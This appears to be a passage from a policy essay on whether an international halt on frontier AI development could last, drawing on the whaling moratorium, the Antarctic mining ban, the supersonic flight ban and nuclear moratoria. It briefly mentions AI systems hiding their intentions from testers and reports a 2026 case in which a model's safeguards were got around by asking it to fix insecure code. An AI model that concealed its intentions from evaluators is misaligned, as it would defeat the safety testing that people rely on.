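Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, made a more careful version of the argument in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She lists human cloning and genetic modification among many technologies that people have slowed or avoided. She finds it interesting that countries have barely pursued modifying humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. If she is right, countries don't always need a treaty to give up an advantage.

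Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued the same year in *Paths Untaken* that restraint is more common than people assume. Abandoned technologies leave little trace in history books, which mostly cover the ones people built. Human cloning partly supports his argument. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* describes it as having seemed inevitable ever since Dolly, and forecasts once put the first human clone at most ten years away. People who call advanced AI inevitable could be making the same mistake.

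Critics of the comparison reply that governments gave up very little when they banned cloning. AI that could do most human work might be the most valuable invention ever made, and its military uses could make it more tempting than nuclear weapons. On this view, the cloning bans show that people can resist things they don't much want. Some critics also cite the bans as a reason to oppose a halt, because several moratoriums on cloning became permanent and an AI pause might too.

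The critics have the stronger argument about cloning itself. Grace's point about genetic modification is harder to dismiss, but a country would benefit from it very slowly. Even if a government began editing embryos on a large scale tomorrow, its rivals would have about twenty years to respond before the children started work. If a country broke an AI halt, its rivals might have a few months. Politicians who gave up genetic enhancement also lost no benefit they could have used while in office.

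Tegmark's remark about China contains a stronger argument than his claim about cloning. A government may restrict a technology in its own interest, whatever its rivals do, if it believes the technology threatens its control. China's government punished a scientist who had brought the country worldwide attention, then tightened its law. But it had not openly supported his project, which offered it no obvious strategic gain. A government would find it much harder to give up a state programme that officials expected to decide the balance of power.

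## Whaling, Antarctic mining and supersonic flight: bans that met commercial pressure

The moratorium on commercial whaling is a better test of how a costly ban would fare than the bans on human cloning, which are weak evidence because hardly anyone had money to lose. When members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the intergovernmental body that sets catch limits, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, several still had whaling fleets and customers for the meat. The moratorium is also the closest precedent for an open-ended halt, because the members adopted it as a pause without agreeing on what would end it.

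### The whaling pause that never ended

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Members were to assess the effects and consider other limits by 1990. Some supporters thought killing whales was wrong, while others wanted to wait until scientists had a better idea of how many were left. Whalers had killed nearly 3 million whales during the twentieth century and had cut many populations by up to 90 percent, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026).

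The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that scientists then spent more than eight years developing a procedure for calculating safe catch limits, which they tested in computer simulations. This is roughly what supporters of an AI halt hope safety researchers would do. The work took longer than planned, and the 1990 deadline passed. In July 1992, 16 of the 28 countries at a meeting in Glasgow voted to set up a monitoring scheme within which the commission could set quotas, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Eleven abstained, and only Norway voted against, because it wanted to end the moratorium immediately. When the commission declined to adopt the catch-limit procedure in 1993, the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. It accepted the procedure a year later.

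Legal whaling still did not resume, because the members had also agreed that a system of inspectors and observers had to come first. That system was still unfinished five years later, according to the International Whaling Commission (1999). Negotiations on it reached an impasse in 2006. In 2010 the members failed to agree on a compromise that would have allowed limited whaling for ten years.

The scientists had therefore met their part of the conditions, but the moratorium continued because the rest had not been met. A government that opposed whaling on principle had no reason to help finish the inspection rules, since finishing them would have brought whaling back. Whaling countries complained that a temporary measure had become permanent without a vote. An AI halt could become permanent in the same way if ending it required meeting both a technical condition that researchers could satisfy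 and a political one that opponents of AI could block.

The voting rules favoured the ban too. Changing the catch limits takes three quarters of the votes (California Coastal Commission, *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal*, 2010), so a little over a quarter of the members can keep them at zero. The same rule also makes stricter protection harder to pass. In October 2026 a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that supporters of whaling put forward a resolution at the same meeting that offered a path back to commercial hunting, but that it was no longer under consideration by the last day. The moratorium remained intact forty years after it took effect.

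### How three countries kept whaling

The whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by formally objecting in time. Norway, Japan, the Soviet Union and Peru all objected to the moratorium. Norway stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season but kept its objection, and lawfully resumed in 1993.

Japan gave up its objection to the whaling ban after the United States threatened to exclude Japanese boats from American fishing grounds. It then issued its whalers permits for scientific research, which the whaling convention allows, and the meat went on sale. By 1988 the United States had ended Japanese fishing in its waters anyway, so it had little left to threaten Japan with. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan skipped one season's hunt there and then started a new programme.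 In 2018 it asked the International Whaling Commission to allow commercial whaling again, lost by 41 votes to 27, and announced that it would leave. It left in mid-2019, and has since hunted commercially in its own waters and stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

Iceland had not objected in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. The other members accepted this by a one-vote margin, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Countries that leave international organisations often return, and a country that regretted signing an AI halt could leave and rejoin with a similar exemption. The remaining members might well accept the exemption to get the country back.

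| Country | Legal route around the moratorium | Recent hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection from the start | Quota of 1,400 minke whales a year, with catches far below it |
| Iceland | Departure in 1992, return in 2002 with a reservation | 80 fin whales by mid-October 2026, after no hunt in 2024 or 2025 |
| Japan | Research permits from 1987, departure in 2019 | Permission to kill up to 412 whales in 2026 |

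### Did the moratorium survive or erode?

The moratorium never fully stopped whaling. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations* (2010) lists 6,361 whales killed in the 1986/87 season, 97 percent of them under objections. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024. That is about 1,100 a year, compared with an average of nearly 30,000 a year over the twentieth century.

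The comparison overstates the moratorium's effect, because catches had already dropped a long way before 1986. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) describes how whalers depleted one species after another. Norway's figures are a fairer guide, since it hunted the same species before and after the moratorium. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, it killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the moratorium and 157 in 1993, when it resumed whaling. Its catch has not returned to the old level, even though the moratorium has never bound it.

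Weak demand probably explains much of this. WAMC reports that people in Japan ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eat roughly 5,000. Only 1 to 2 percent of Norwegians eat it regularly, and tourists eat most of what Iceland produces. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because they would not have made enough money, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Norway's whalers leave much of their quota unused, and Japan now allows fewer whales to be caught than the 600 or more it killed for "research" in 2018, its last full year as a member of the International Whaling Commission. If the moratorium had been the main constraint, catches should have grown once a country escaped it.

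The moratorium may have caused some of the fall in demand, since a generation of Japanese children grew up with little whale meat in the shops. But most of the decline in Japan came before 1986, as catches shrank and families became able to afford other meat. An AI halt could not count on a similar fall in demand, because people would still be using AI every day.

Japan's government did not comply with the whaling ban and subsidised whaling for decades after most of the customers had gone, largely because it saw the ban as foreign interference with a national tradition. It also won allies, including Antigua and Barbuda, which has never hunted whales commercially but has repeatedly called for an end to the moratorium. In 2024 the country's commissioner to the International Whaling Commission was asked about a bargain with Japan. According to OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies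 Antigua und Barbuda*, he cited more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" In a poll that OceanCare describes, 68 percent of the islands' people did not know that their government supported commercial whaling. Environmental groups told Rhein-Zeitung that these allies now represent Japan's interests in the commission, which Japan has left. A country that left an AI halt could likewise keep working to end it.

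On balance, the moratorium survived. Nobody repealed it, the departures did not lead many other countries to leave, and whaling has shrunk from a worldwide industry to three national ones. Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in spring 2027 that could permanently end whaling there. But the moratorium has never worked as a complete prohibition, because some whaling has continued every season since it began.

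### The ban on Antarctic mining

Governments almost legalised mining in Antarctica before they banned it. In 1988 they finished an agreement that would have allowed mining under strict regulation. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts that Australia and France then refused to bring it into force. The Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, went against his officials' advice, partly under pressure from the opposition at home, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*. By 1991 the governments had signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research and came into force in 1998.

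The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. That is the first year in which a single government can demand a conference to review it. Until then, changing the ban takes the consent of every Consultative Party, meaning every country with a vote in Antarctic affairs. From 2048 the rules are slightly looser. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that a majority of those countries would have to adopt any change, including three quarters of the 26 that had a vote in 1991. Three quarters would then have to ratify it, including all 26. Any one of the 26, which include the United States, Russia, China and Belgium, could therefore block a change.

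Even a successful vote would not by itself open Antarctica to mining. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* keeps the ban in place until a binding legal regime is in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Fixed-term agreements lack this protection against a gap between the old rule and the new one. An AI halt could use almost the same wording, so that a government that wanted to resume training larger models would first have to help build the system that would regulate them.

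In 1991 the United States insisted on one way round the rule. If a review conference adopts a change and the change has not come into force within three years, any country may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. No country could leave this way before about 2053, and only then if a majority had voted for the change. The drafters seem to have accepted that a ban with no legal exit might tempt some government to violate it.

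The Antarctic mining ban has faced very little commercial pressure, as far as anyone can tell. Ice covers all but a tiny fraction of the continent to an average depth of about two kilometres, the surrounding seas are dangerous, and nobody has shown that Antarctica contains a deposit worth the cost of extraction. Governments give up little by repeating their support for the ban. All 29 Consultative Parties did so in 2016, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016), and they did so again at Helsinki in 2023.

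Russia has come closest to testing the Antarctic mining ban. Daily Maverick (2024) mapped the seismic surveys that Russian ships have carried out around the continent since the ban came into force. These surveys show the layers of rock under the seabed, which interest both geologists and oil companies. Russia calls the work scientific research, which the ban allows. Inspectors could easily spot a mine or a drilling rig, but they cannot tell by looking at a survey ship how its owners plan to use the data. Like Japan's research whaling, the surveys suggest that exemptions for research are hard to police.

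The Antarctic mining ban might survive the discovery of a rich, accessible deposit, but its first 28 years are little evidence of whether it would. They are better evidence for the ban's design. Opponents of an AI halt with similar rules would have to persuade dozens of governments, far more than under a two-country Executive Council like the one in the MIRI draft.

### Supersonic flight over the United States

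The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land is a useful example of companies and a president undoing a ban that had stood for more than fifty years. One country's regulator imposed it, so it is not evidence of whether rivals can keep a bargain with each other.

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people under its path hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months to test whether residents would get used to them. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent, while the share who felt more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent. Residents filed more than 5,000 damage claims. The physicist William Shurcliff then started a citizens' campaign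 against the government's plan for an American supersonic airliner. Congress cut off funding for the airliner in 1971, and the FAA imposed the ban two years later.

By the time the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, it no longer had a supersonic airliner of its own to protect. The main losers were foreign. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that began carrying passengers in 1976, flew mostly over oceans, and only two airlines, both state-owned at the time, ever operated it. An AI halt, by contrast, would begin when the industry was at its wealthiest.

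The 1973 rule also contained something like an exit criterion, but no numerical threshold. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms and did not object to speed itself. The agency banned all flight above the speed of sound because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom. It also foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it let companies apply for permission to test such aircraft.

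For decades few companies had a reason to challenge the ban. The FAA asked for information about future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed takeoff and landing noise limits for them in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994. Interest revived in the 2010s, and in 2018 Congress told the agency to take the lead on supersonic rules. On 10 February 2025 the American start-up Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. It used a technique called Mach cutoff, which involves flying at a height and speed where the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upwards.

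President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban less than four months later, in June 2025. Boom had openly campaigned for this. In August the agency held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations, who supported replacing the speed limit with a limit on booms. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025 for the repeal, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the FAA did not publish a proposal until July 2026. Meanwhile, the House of Representatives had passed a bill with the same aim, which was pending in the Senate when Free Times published *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). In November 2026 the repeal was still a proposal, and the 1973 rule remained in force.

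Under the proposal, an airline could fly at any speed as long as the boom's pressure at ground level stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde works out to about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times as much. Each operator would propose how to prove it could meet the limit, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the proof.

Popular Science objects that the FAA is acting before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. The objection would be stronger if the proposal allowed quieter booms, but the FAA has set the limit low enough to exclude them, pending more research by NASA. Arguably, the reason for a total ban has weakened and the proposal keeps a good part of the protection. Supporters of an AI halt might be content with a similar outcome, but less so with the process. A president set the deadline before the FAA had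 settled on a limit, and the FAA consulted the companies that stood to gain before it wrote the proposal.

Those companies were also tiny compared with AI companies. *Supersonic again*, a blog post from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, calls Boom's planned airliner the only serious contender and doubts that it will enter service before the early 2030s. Boom still has to build its own engine, and in December 2025 it began making power turbines for AI data centres to help pay for it. Yet a president and a majority of the House were willing to act before Boom had an airliner to sell. Boom had a good technical argument and could appeal to national pride, as the order's title, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", suggests. AI companies would have both advantages and far more money.

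### How the bans compare with an AI halt

| Ban | What it takes to end it | Profit forgone | Detecting a violation | Damage from one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Three quarters of the votes, plus an agreed inspection scheme | Moderate in 1982, small now | Fairly easy at sea, though false reporting has worked | Fewer whales, but time to respond |
| Antarctic mining | Unanimity until 2048, then large majorities and a mining regime in force | Unknown and probably small so far | Easy for a mine, hard for disguised prospecting | Local pollution and a possible rush for claims |
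| Supersonic flight over US land | A new rule from one agency, or an act of Congress | Small until recently | Very easy, since people hear the boom | A loud noise and some broken windows |
| AI halt under the MIRI draft | Agreement between the United States and China | Possibly trillions of dollars | Fairly easy for large training runs now, harder later | Possibly a catastrophe nobody could reverse |

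The supersonic flight ban, which one government could change alone, is now the closest of the three to repeal. The bans on whaling and Antarctic mining, which need broad international consent to lift, are intact. This fits the idea that strict exit terms protect a ban, but the supersonic ban also faced a new technology that addressed the original complaint. The whaling moratorium might not have lasted either if a new technology had addressed the objection to killing whales.

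Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, Soviet whalers concealed about 180,000 of the whales they killed, many from protected species, and this became known only in 1993. The fleets had government inspectors on board, but the inspectors were also Soviet. A file containing an AI model is much easier to hide than a factory ship, so an AI halt would need inspectors from outside the country being inspected.

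The last column shows the clearest difference between AI and the other cases. When Norway resumed whaling in 1993, Australia had no new reason to start, because catching more whales gave Norway no power over Australia. Other governments had decades to argue with Norway, and most whale populations could recover in the meantime. A Russian mine in Antarctica would be more provocative, but other countries would have years of warning. An AI halt might not last long with even one defector, though the whaling moratorium could be useful with three.

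### Why three cases cannot give a survival rate

How many of these bans have survived depends on what counts as survival. All three have survived if each rule only has to be legally in force still. The number falls to two if the supersonic ban is counted as lost, and to one if the whaling ban also has to have stopped whaling. The remaining ban, on Antarctic mining, has hardly met any pressure.

Three cases would be too few to estimate how often such bans survive, even if everyone agreed on which of the three had. If they were a random sample and all three had survived, a true survival rate of only 37 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05. If two had survived, the true rate could be as low as 14 percent by the same standard.

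These bans are also far from a random sample. People looking for precedents usually start from bans they have heard of, and they are more likely to have heard of bans that still exist, because officials, journalists and anniversaries keep drawing attention to them. If 30 of 100 bans last, and a researcher has heard of 80 percent of those but only 20 percent of the 70 that failed, the researcher's list will contain 24 survivors and 14 failures. Bans will then appear to last 63 percent of the time, rather than 30 percent.

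A less famous but closely related failure is the five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons that governments agreed to at The Hague in 1899. They renewed it in 1907, after the first aeroplanes had flown, but Germany, France and Russia did not join, and within a decade aircraft were bombing cities.

The bias can also run the other way. Maas argued that people may forget technologies they quietly abandoned, whereas the failure of alcohol prohibition in the United States is well known. To estimate a survival rate, researchers would need a list of every ban adopted in some period, whether or not it lasted. They would also need to record how much the people restrained by each ban had to give up, because governments could learn very little about a halt on AI from an average made up mostly of bans that required little sacrifice.

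## How a halt could be made to last, and the risk that it never ends

The whaling moratorium lasted partly because its rules made it hard to lift, even after scientists had worked out how to set safe catch limits. Anyone drafting an AI halt would face the same problem, because most of the measures that could protect it from companies, impatient voters or a hostile new president would also make it harder to end once it was no longer needed.

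### Making it pointless to leave

Barriers to withdrawal mainly protect a halt against changes of leadership. On its own, the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft would only give a new president a year to prepare. The rule that a departing country must first give up its large chip clusters is a stronger protection, because a country that left lawfully would have fewer chips than it had as a member.

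A great power could ignore that rule if the chips were on its own territory. Governments could prepare for this by keeping most of their computing capacity in third countries from the start. Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra's training run took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If the United States kept only 20,000 chips at home, a similar run would take 20 to 30 months, assuming that a fifth of the chips would take five times as long. To train faster, a president who abandoned the halt would have to seize the other chips or persuade the host countries to return them.

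This would also make American companies and hospitals depend on foreign data centres, and a host country might take the chips for itself. The protection would weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, after two years the 20,000 chips at home could do the same job in about two to three and a half months.

Governments could keep such limits up to date by basing them on a minimum breakout time, as *AI breakout time* suggests. They could then tighten the limits as methods improved, and everyone would know the reason. But they would have to agree on how fast a secret team could work, which nobody could observe. A government that wanted looser limits would argue that such a team would be slow.

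### The hardwired pause

Under the ten-year pause that researchers proposed in October 2026, chipmakers would switch from making chips that can train models efficiently to making inference-only chips. This would be possible because training requires some operations that inference, or running a finished model, does not. Once enough inference-only chips were available, governments would phase out the old ones. Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips could also block any model that hadn't passed safety standards.

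Some chips already have one model's design and weights (the numbers it learned in training) built into their circuits. Few customers want them, because better models soon make them obsolete. A halt would remove that drawback, as Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

The hardwired pause would protect a halt against a hostile president better than a withdrawal clause would. If a president decided to resume development in the eighth year, when few training chips were left, the country would have to restart chip production, and other governments could intervene at several points in the supply chain. Each of ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and the Dutch company depends on mirrors from a single German firm. A president with one four-year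 term might leave office before anyone had trained a model on the new chips.

The plan would also relieve some of the commercial pressure, because chipmakers could sell replacements for most of the world's AI chips. But Nvidia would lose the growth its investors expect from ever larger training runs, so it might oppose the plan anyway.

The protection would be weakest at the beginning because, until the new chips were ready, governments would have to find the existing ones and check how their owners used them. Fithian thinks sales records and tax returns would reveal the vast majority, since a company that hides $10 million of equipment from the tax authorities loses a large deduction. He concedes that the tools for verifying how the chips are used need more work.

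Better algorithms would also undermine a phase-out. Suppose the stock of training chips halves every two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.5-fold a year, the effective computing power of the remaining chips would grow by only about 6 percent a year. If it falls threefold a year, their effective computing power would roughly double every year. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

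They argue that the United States and China would keep such an agreement because the two countries are in a repeated game, in which each may gain less by cheating today than it would lose once cooperation collapsed. This is a good argument about small violations, but it is weaker against a breakout, because a country that expected to win a decisive lead would not expect much of the game to remain. They also admit that politicians in both countries may lack the patience for a long pause.

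They also caution that the owners of approved models could become privileged monopolists. Governments could regulate prices, but the halt would still protect the owners from new competitors, so the owners might lobby to prolong it after it had stopped being useful.

### Leaving today's AI in use

A halt would be easier for the public to accept if people kept the AI they already had. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), many people who hear about slowing AI imagine someone switching off ChatGPT. A halt need not do that. Semafor's *View* argues that existing capabilities could support years of innovation and growth if more data centres are built. If that is right, the public would lose less from a halt than its critics suppose, and investors in data centres could still make money.

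Under a proposal from IFP, an American think tank, governments would give companies incentives to shift resources away from automated AI research if that research passed an agreed danger threshold. Companies could, for example, move computing power and skilled staff into running existing AI and finding new applications for it.

Existing AI would keep improving during a halt, however. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can get more out of a trained model by using more compute when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, generate many answers and choose among them, or connect it to software that lets it work as an agent. A model trained below 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier performance this way. Visible improvements would help keep the public patient, but they would also weaken the halt. The hardwired pause wouldn't prevent them, and it might speed them up by filling data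 centres with fast inference chips.

Some permitted models might be able to do forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors would need to watch virtually every cluster that could run such a model to be confident that nobody was using one for that purpose. Letting people keep powerful models would therefore make a halt more popular with voters but more intrusive to enforce.

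### Paying the losers

Governments could also win over some opponents by offering them benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Sharing the infrastructure would cost the United States and China little, since it would already exist, and a country that relied on it would risk losing access by cheating.

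Compensating shareholders would cost far more. Covering Anthropic's loss in the earlier illustration would take about $1.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual US federal spending. No government is likely to pay that, and voters might resent paying even a small part of it.

Researchers would be much cheaper to compensate. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical researchers at the leading AI companies $1 million a year to work on safety or permitted applications would cost $5 billion a year. For similar reasons, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia set up a centre in Moscow in the 1990s to fund civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Some AI researchers might need little persuading. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated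 AI development.

Annual payments would work better than a single large one, because someone who had already been paid in full could still campaign to end the halt. But annual payments would give their recipients, like the owners of approved models, a reason to keep the halt going.

### The prediction that a halt would never end

Some critics worry instead that a halt would last too long. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. One contributor argued that moratoria tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans, and that an AI pause could easily become indefinite.

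The contributor put the chance of an indefinite pause between 10 and 50 percent. To count as an indefinite pause, legal restrictions imposed by society would have to delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever. Advanced AI meant systems that could automate nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent thinking.

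This is the chance that such restrictions come about at all, not the chance that a halt would persist once it had begun. If governments have a 40 percent chance of ever starting a serious halt, an overall estimate of 10 percent implies that a halt, once started, has a one in four chance of lasting that long. An overall estimate of 50 percent would be impossible, because it would exceed the chance of a halt starting.

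The contributor's main reason was that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. A system might hide its intentions even from careful testers, so a standard of proof that regulators set today might go unmet for decades. Governments could also become afraid to lift a halt. If computing power kept accumulating while training stopped, developers could use all of it at once when the halt ended, and capabilities might jump suddenly. The longer governments waited, the bigger the jump would be and the more reason they would have to keep waiting.

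People who supported a halt to protect their jobs would also help it last, but they would have no reason to stop supporting it when researchers solved the safety problem.

### Checking the examples

The claim that moratoria either end quickly or become permanent leaves out moratoria that a party breaks. One of the contributor's examples was the nuclear testing pause that began in 1958, which the critic described as leading to the treaty of 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but let both countries keep testing underground.

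The line between quick and lasting moratoria is also blurred. The contributor listed the American pause on funding for gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, among the moratoria that ended quickly. But that pause lasted over three years, from October 2014 to December 2017, which is more than six times as long as the AI pause requested in the 2023 open letter.

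Germany's nuclear moratorium is a better example of a temporary halt becoming permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close all of Germany's reactors by the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy shortage, the government extended the deadline for the last three only to April 2023.

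The 2011 vote largely restored an older policy that had broad support after decades of protest. A centre-left government had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had weakened it only in late 2010, by letting reactors run for an average of 12 more years. The case suggests that an accident can give an existing movement the chance to make a temporary ban permanent, and an AI halt might also begin with an accident. Because parliament made the change deliberately, the case does not show that a temporary measure becomes permanent just because nobody ends it.

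In 2021 the German government also agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation to settle disputes over the phase-out. AI companies would have far more to claim.

The critic's other nuclear case was the United States, where building reactors is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. The critic's point was that regulators can effectively ban a technology by continually adding requirements. Regulation did raise costs, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1979, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and projects were running far over budget. Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed new reactors at several sites, but utilities finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They never started building most of the others, partly because natural gas was cheap.

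American reactors produce about a third more electricity than they did in 1990, because operators learned to keep them running for more of the year. AI companies could likewise get more from existing models during a halt. The larger difference is that AI companies would want to train new models from the first day of a halt, whereas utilities had cheaper alternatives to nuclear power.

### A stop that ended sooner than expected

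An American government order in June 2026 was an informal test of the claim about proving safety. The White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning that someone had got around Fable's safeguards. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the problem. thezvi, in *AI #173*, called that impossible because the supposed attack was just asking the model to fix insecure code. Any model that can do this well can also help an attacker find the flaws.

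The stop was over by 1 July. *The Law of Stop* reports that the government restored access in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a separate program that blocks certain requests. If thezvi was right, officials settled for less than the condition they had announced.

This halt covered the use of two finished models, and customers who had just lost them wanted them back. A halt on development would cause less urgent complaints because it wouldn't take away models that customers already use. Still, governments can lower a standard that they find inconvenient. A requirement for proof that nobody can provide might make a halt permanent, or it might lead officials to accept a weak substitute. The second outcome seems more likely where the companies are rich and the officials want the technology, as they do in Washington and Beijing.

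### What an overlong halt would cost

Roughly the most optimistic assumption about safe superintelligence is that it would end nearly all deaths from disease and old age. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. If we make that assumption and count only people alive today, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. For someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, a halt that removed it completely would be worth at most about 14 years of waiting. For someone who thinks it is 50 percent, the limit would be about 90 years, but the true figure is lower because most people alive today would have died by then.

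Those limits would be much longer if superintelligence prevented only some deaths, or took decades to do so. Counting future people would lengthen them far more. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. How long is too long therefore depends heavily on ethics, and better safety research won't settle that dispute.

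Bostrom has since listed a build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). That paper models the effect for a single AI company. While the company pauses, it still bears the risk from its current model. Its computing power keeps growing, so it later passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to total risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. A 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8, when the model on hold is more dangerous, raises total risk.

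The model therefore gives some reason to doubt that a sudden jump after a pause must be harmful. But it assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger at any moment and halves how long it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. If haste makes developers careless, faster progress could be much worse. The paper also finds that if computing power doesn't grow and nobody learns anything, a pause only adds risk.

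During an open-ended halt, the harm from waiting can grow without limit as long as people keep using risky models, while the later reduction in risk cannot exceed the initial risk. A hardwired pause would prevent most of the build-up in training chips that makes critics fear the end of a halt. Its benefits would then depend almost entirely on what safety researchers learned during the pause.

The most serious drawback critics raise is political. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, from the 2023 debate, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. If inspectors had to monitor research and private computers for decades, governments could use the same powers against their opponents. A tyranny might also keep the halt going for its own purposes.

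Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule but think the present course creates more, since advanced AI could itself be used for mass surveillance. Others who favour a pause reply that governments would abandon it long before they accepted a world police state. That is plausible, but it means the halt would end once enforcement became too intrusive, which is a separate objection to the halt.

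Supporters also deny wanting to stop AI forever. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a pause until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The supporters' best argument is that governments could end a halt that had lasted too long, but nobody could reverse human extinction. This argument holds only if the halt's rules allow governments to end it.

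### Preventing an early end without blocking a justified one

Regular reviews could give impatient voters a date to look forward to and let governments end a halt that was no longer needed, but they could also lead governments to end it too soon. How well reviews worked would depend on the voting rule and on how much the reviewers knew.

Suppose nine experts vote every year on whether development can safely resume. Each judges correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others and of earlier votes. The table compares a simple majority with a rule that requires seven votes, and shows what happens if better evidence raises each expert's accuracy to 85 percent.

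| Votes needed | Accuracy of each expert | Chance of lifting the halt too early within ten years | Average number of yearly reviews before a justified lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 70% | 65% | 1.1 |
| 7 of 9 | 70% | 4% | 2.2 |
| 5 of 9 | 85% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 7 of 9 | 85% | Less than 0.1% | 1.2 |

Requiring seven votes greatly reduces the danger of ending the halt early and delays a justified end by only about a year. That would be an excellent trade-off if the experts voted honestly. But if three of the nine opposed AI on principle, as some members of the whaling commission opposed whaling, the panel could not reach seven votes however good the evidence was. Experts who relied on the same flawed test would also make the same mistake, so the real chance of a wrong decision could be much higher than the figures in the table.

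Better evidence makes a halt less likely to end too early and helps it end sooner once that is justified. During a halt, though, researchers couldn't normally test their methods on stronger systems. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. If a preserve let researchers train somewhat stronger models under close supervision, the reviewers would have new results to judge as well as old ones.

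A preserve would be dangerous because its staff would learn how to build better AI and the country hosting it might seize it. Governments could limit the danger of seizure by keeping the preserve too small to support a quick breakout, but they might then learn little from it about the much larger systems that worry them most.

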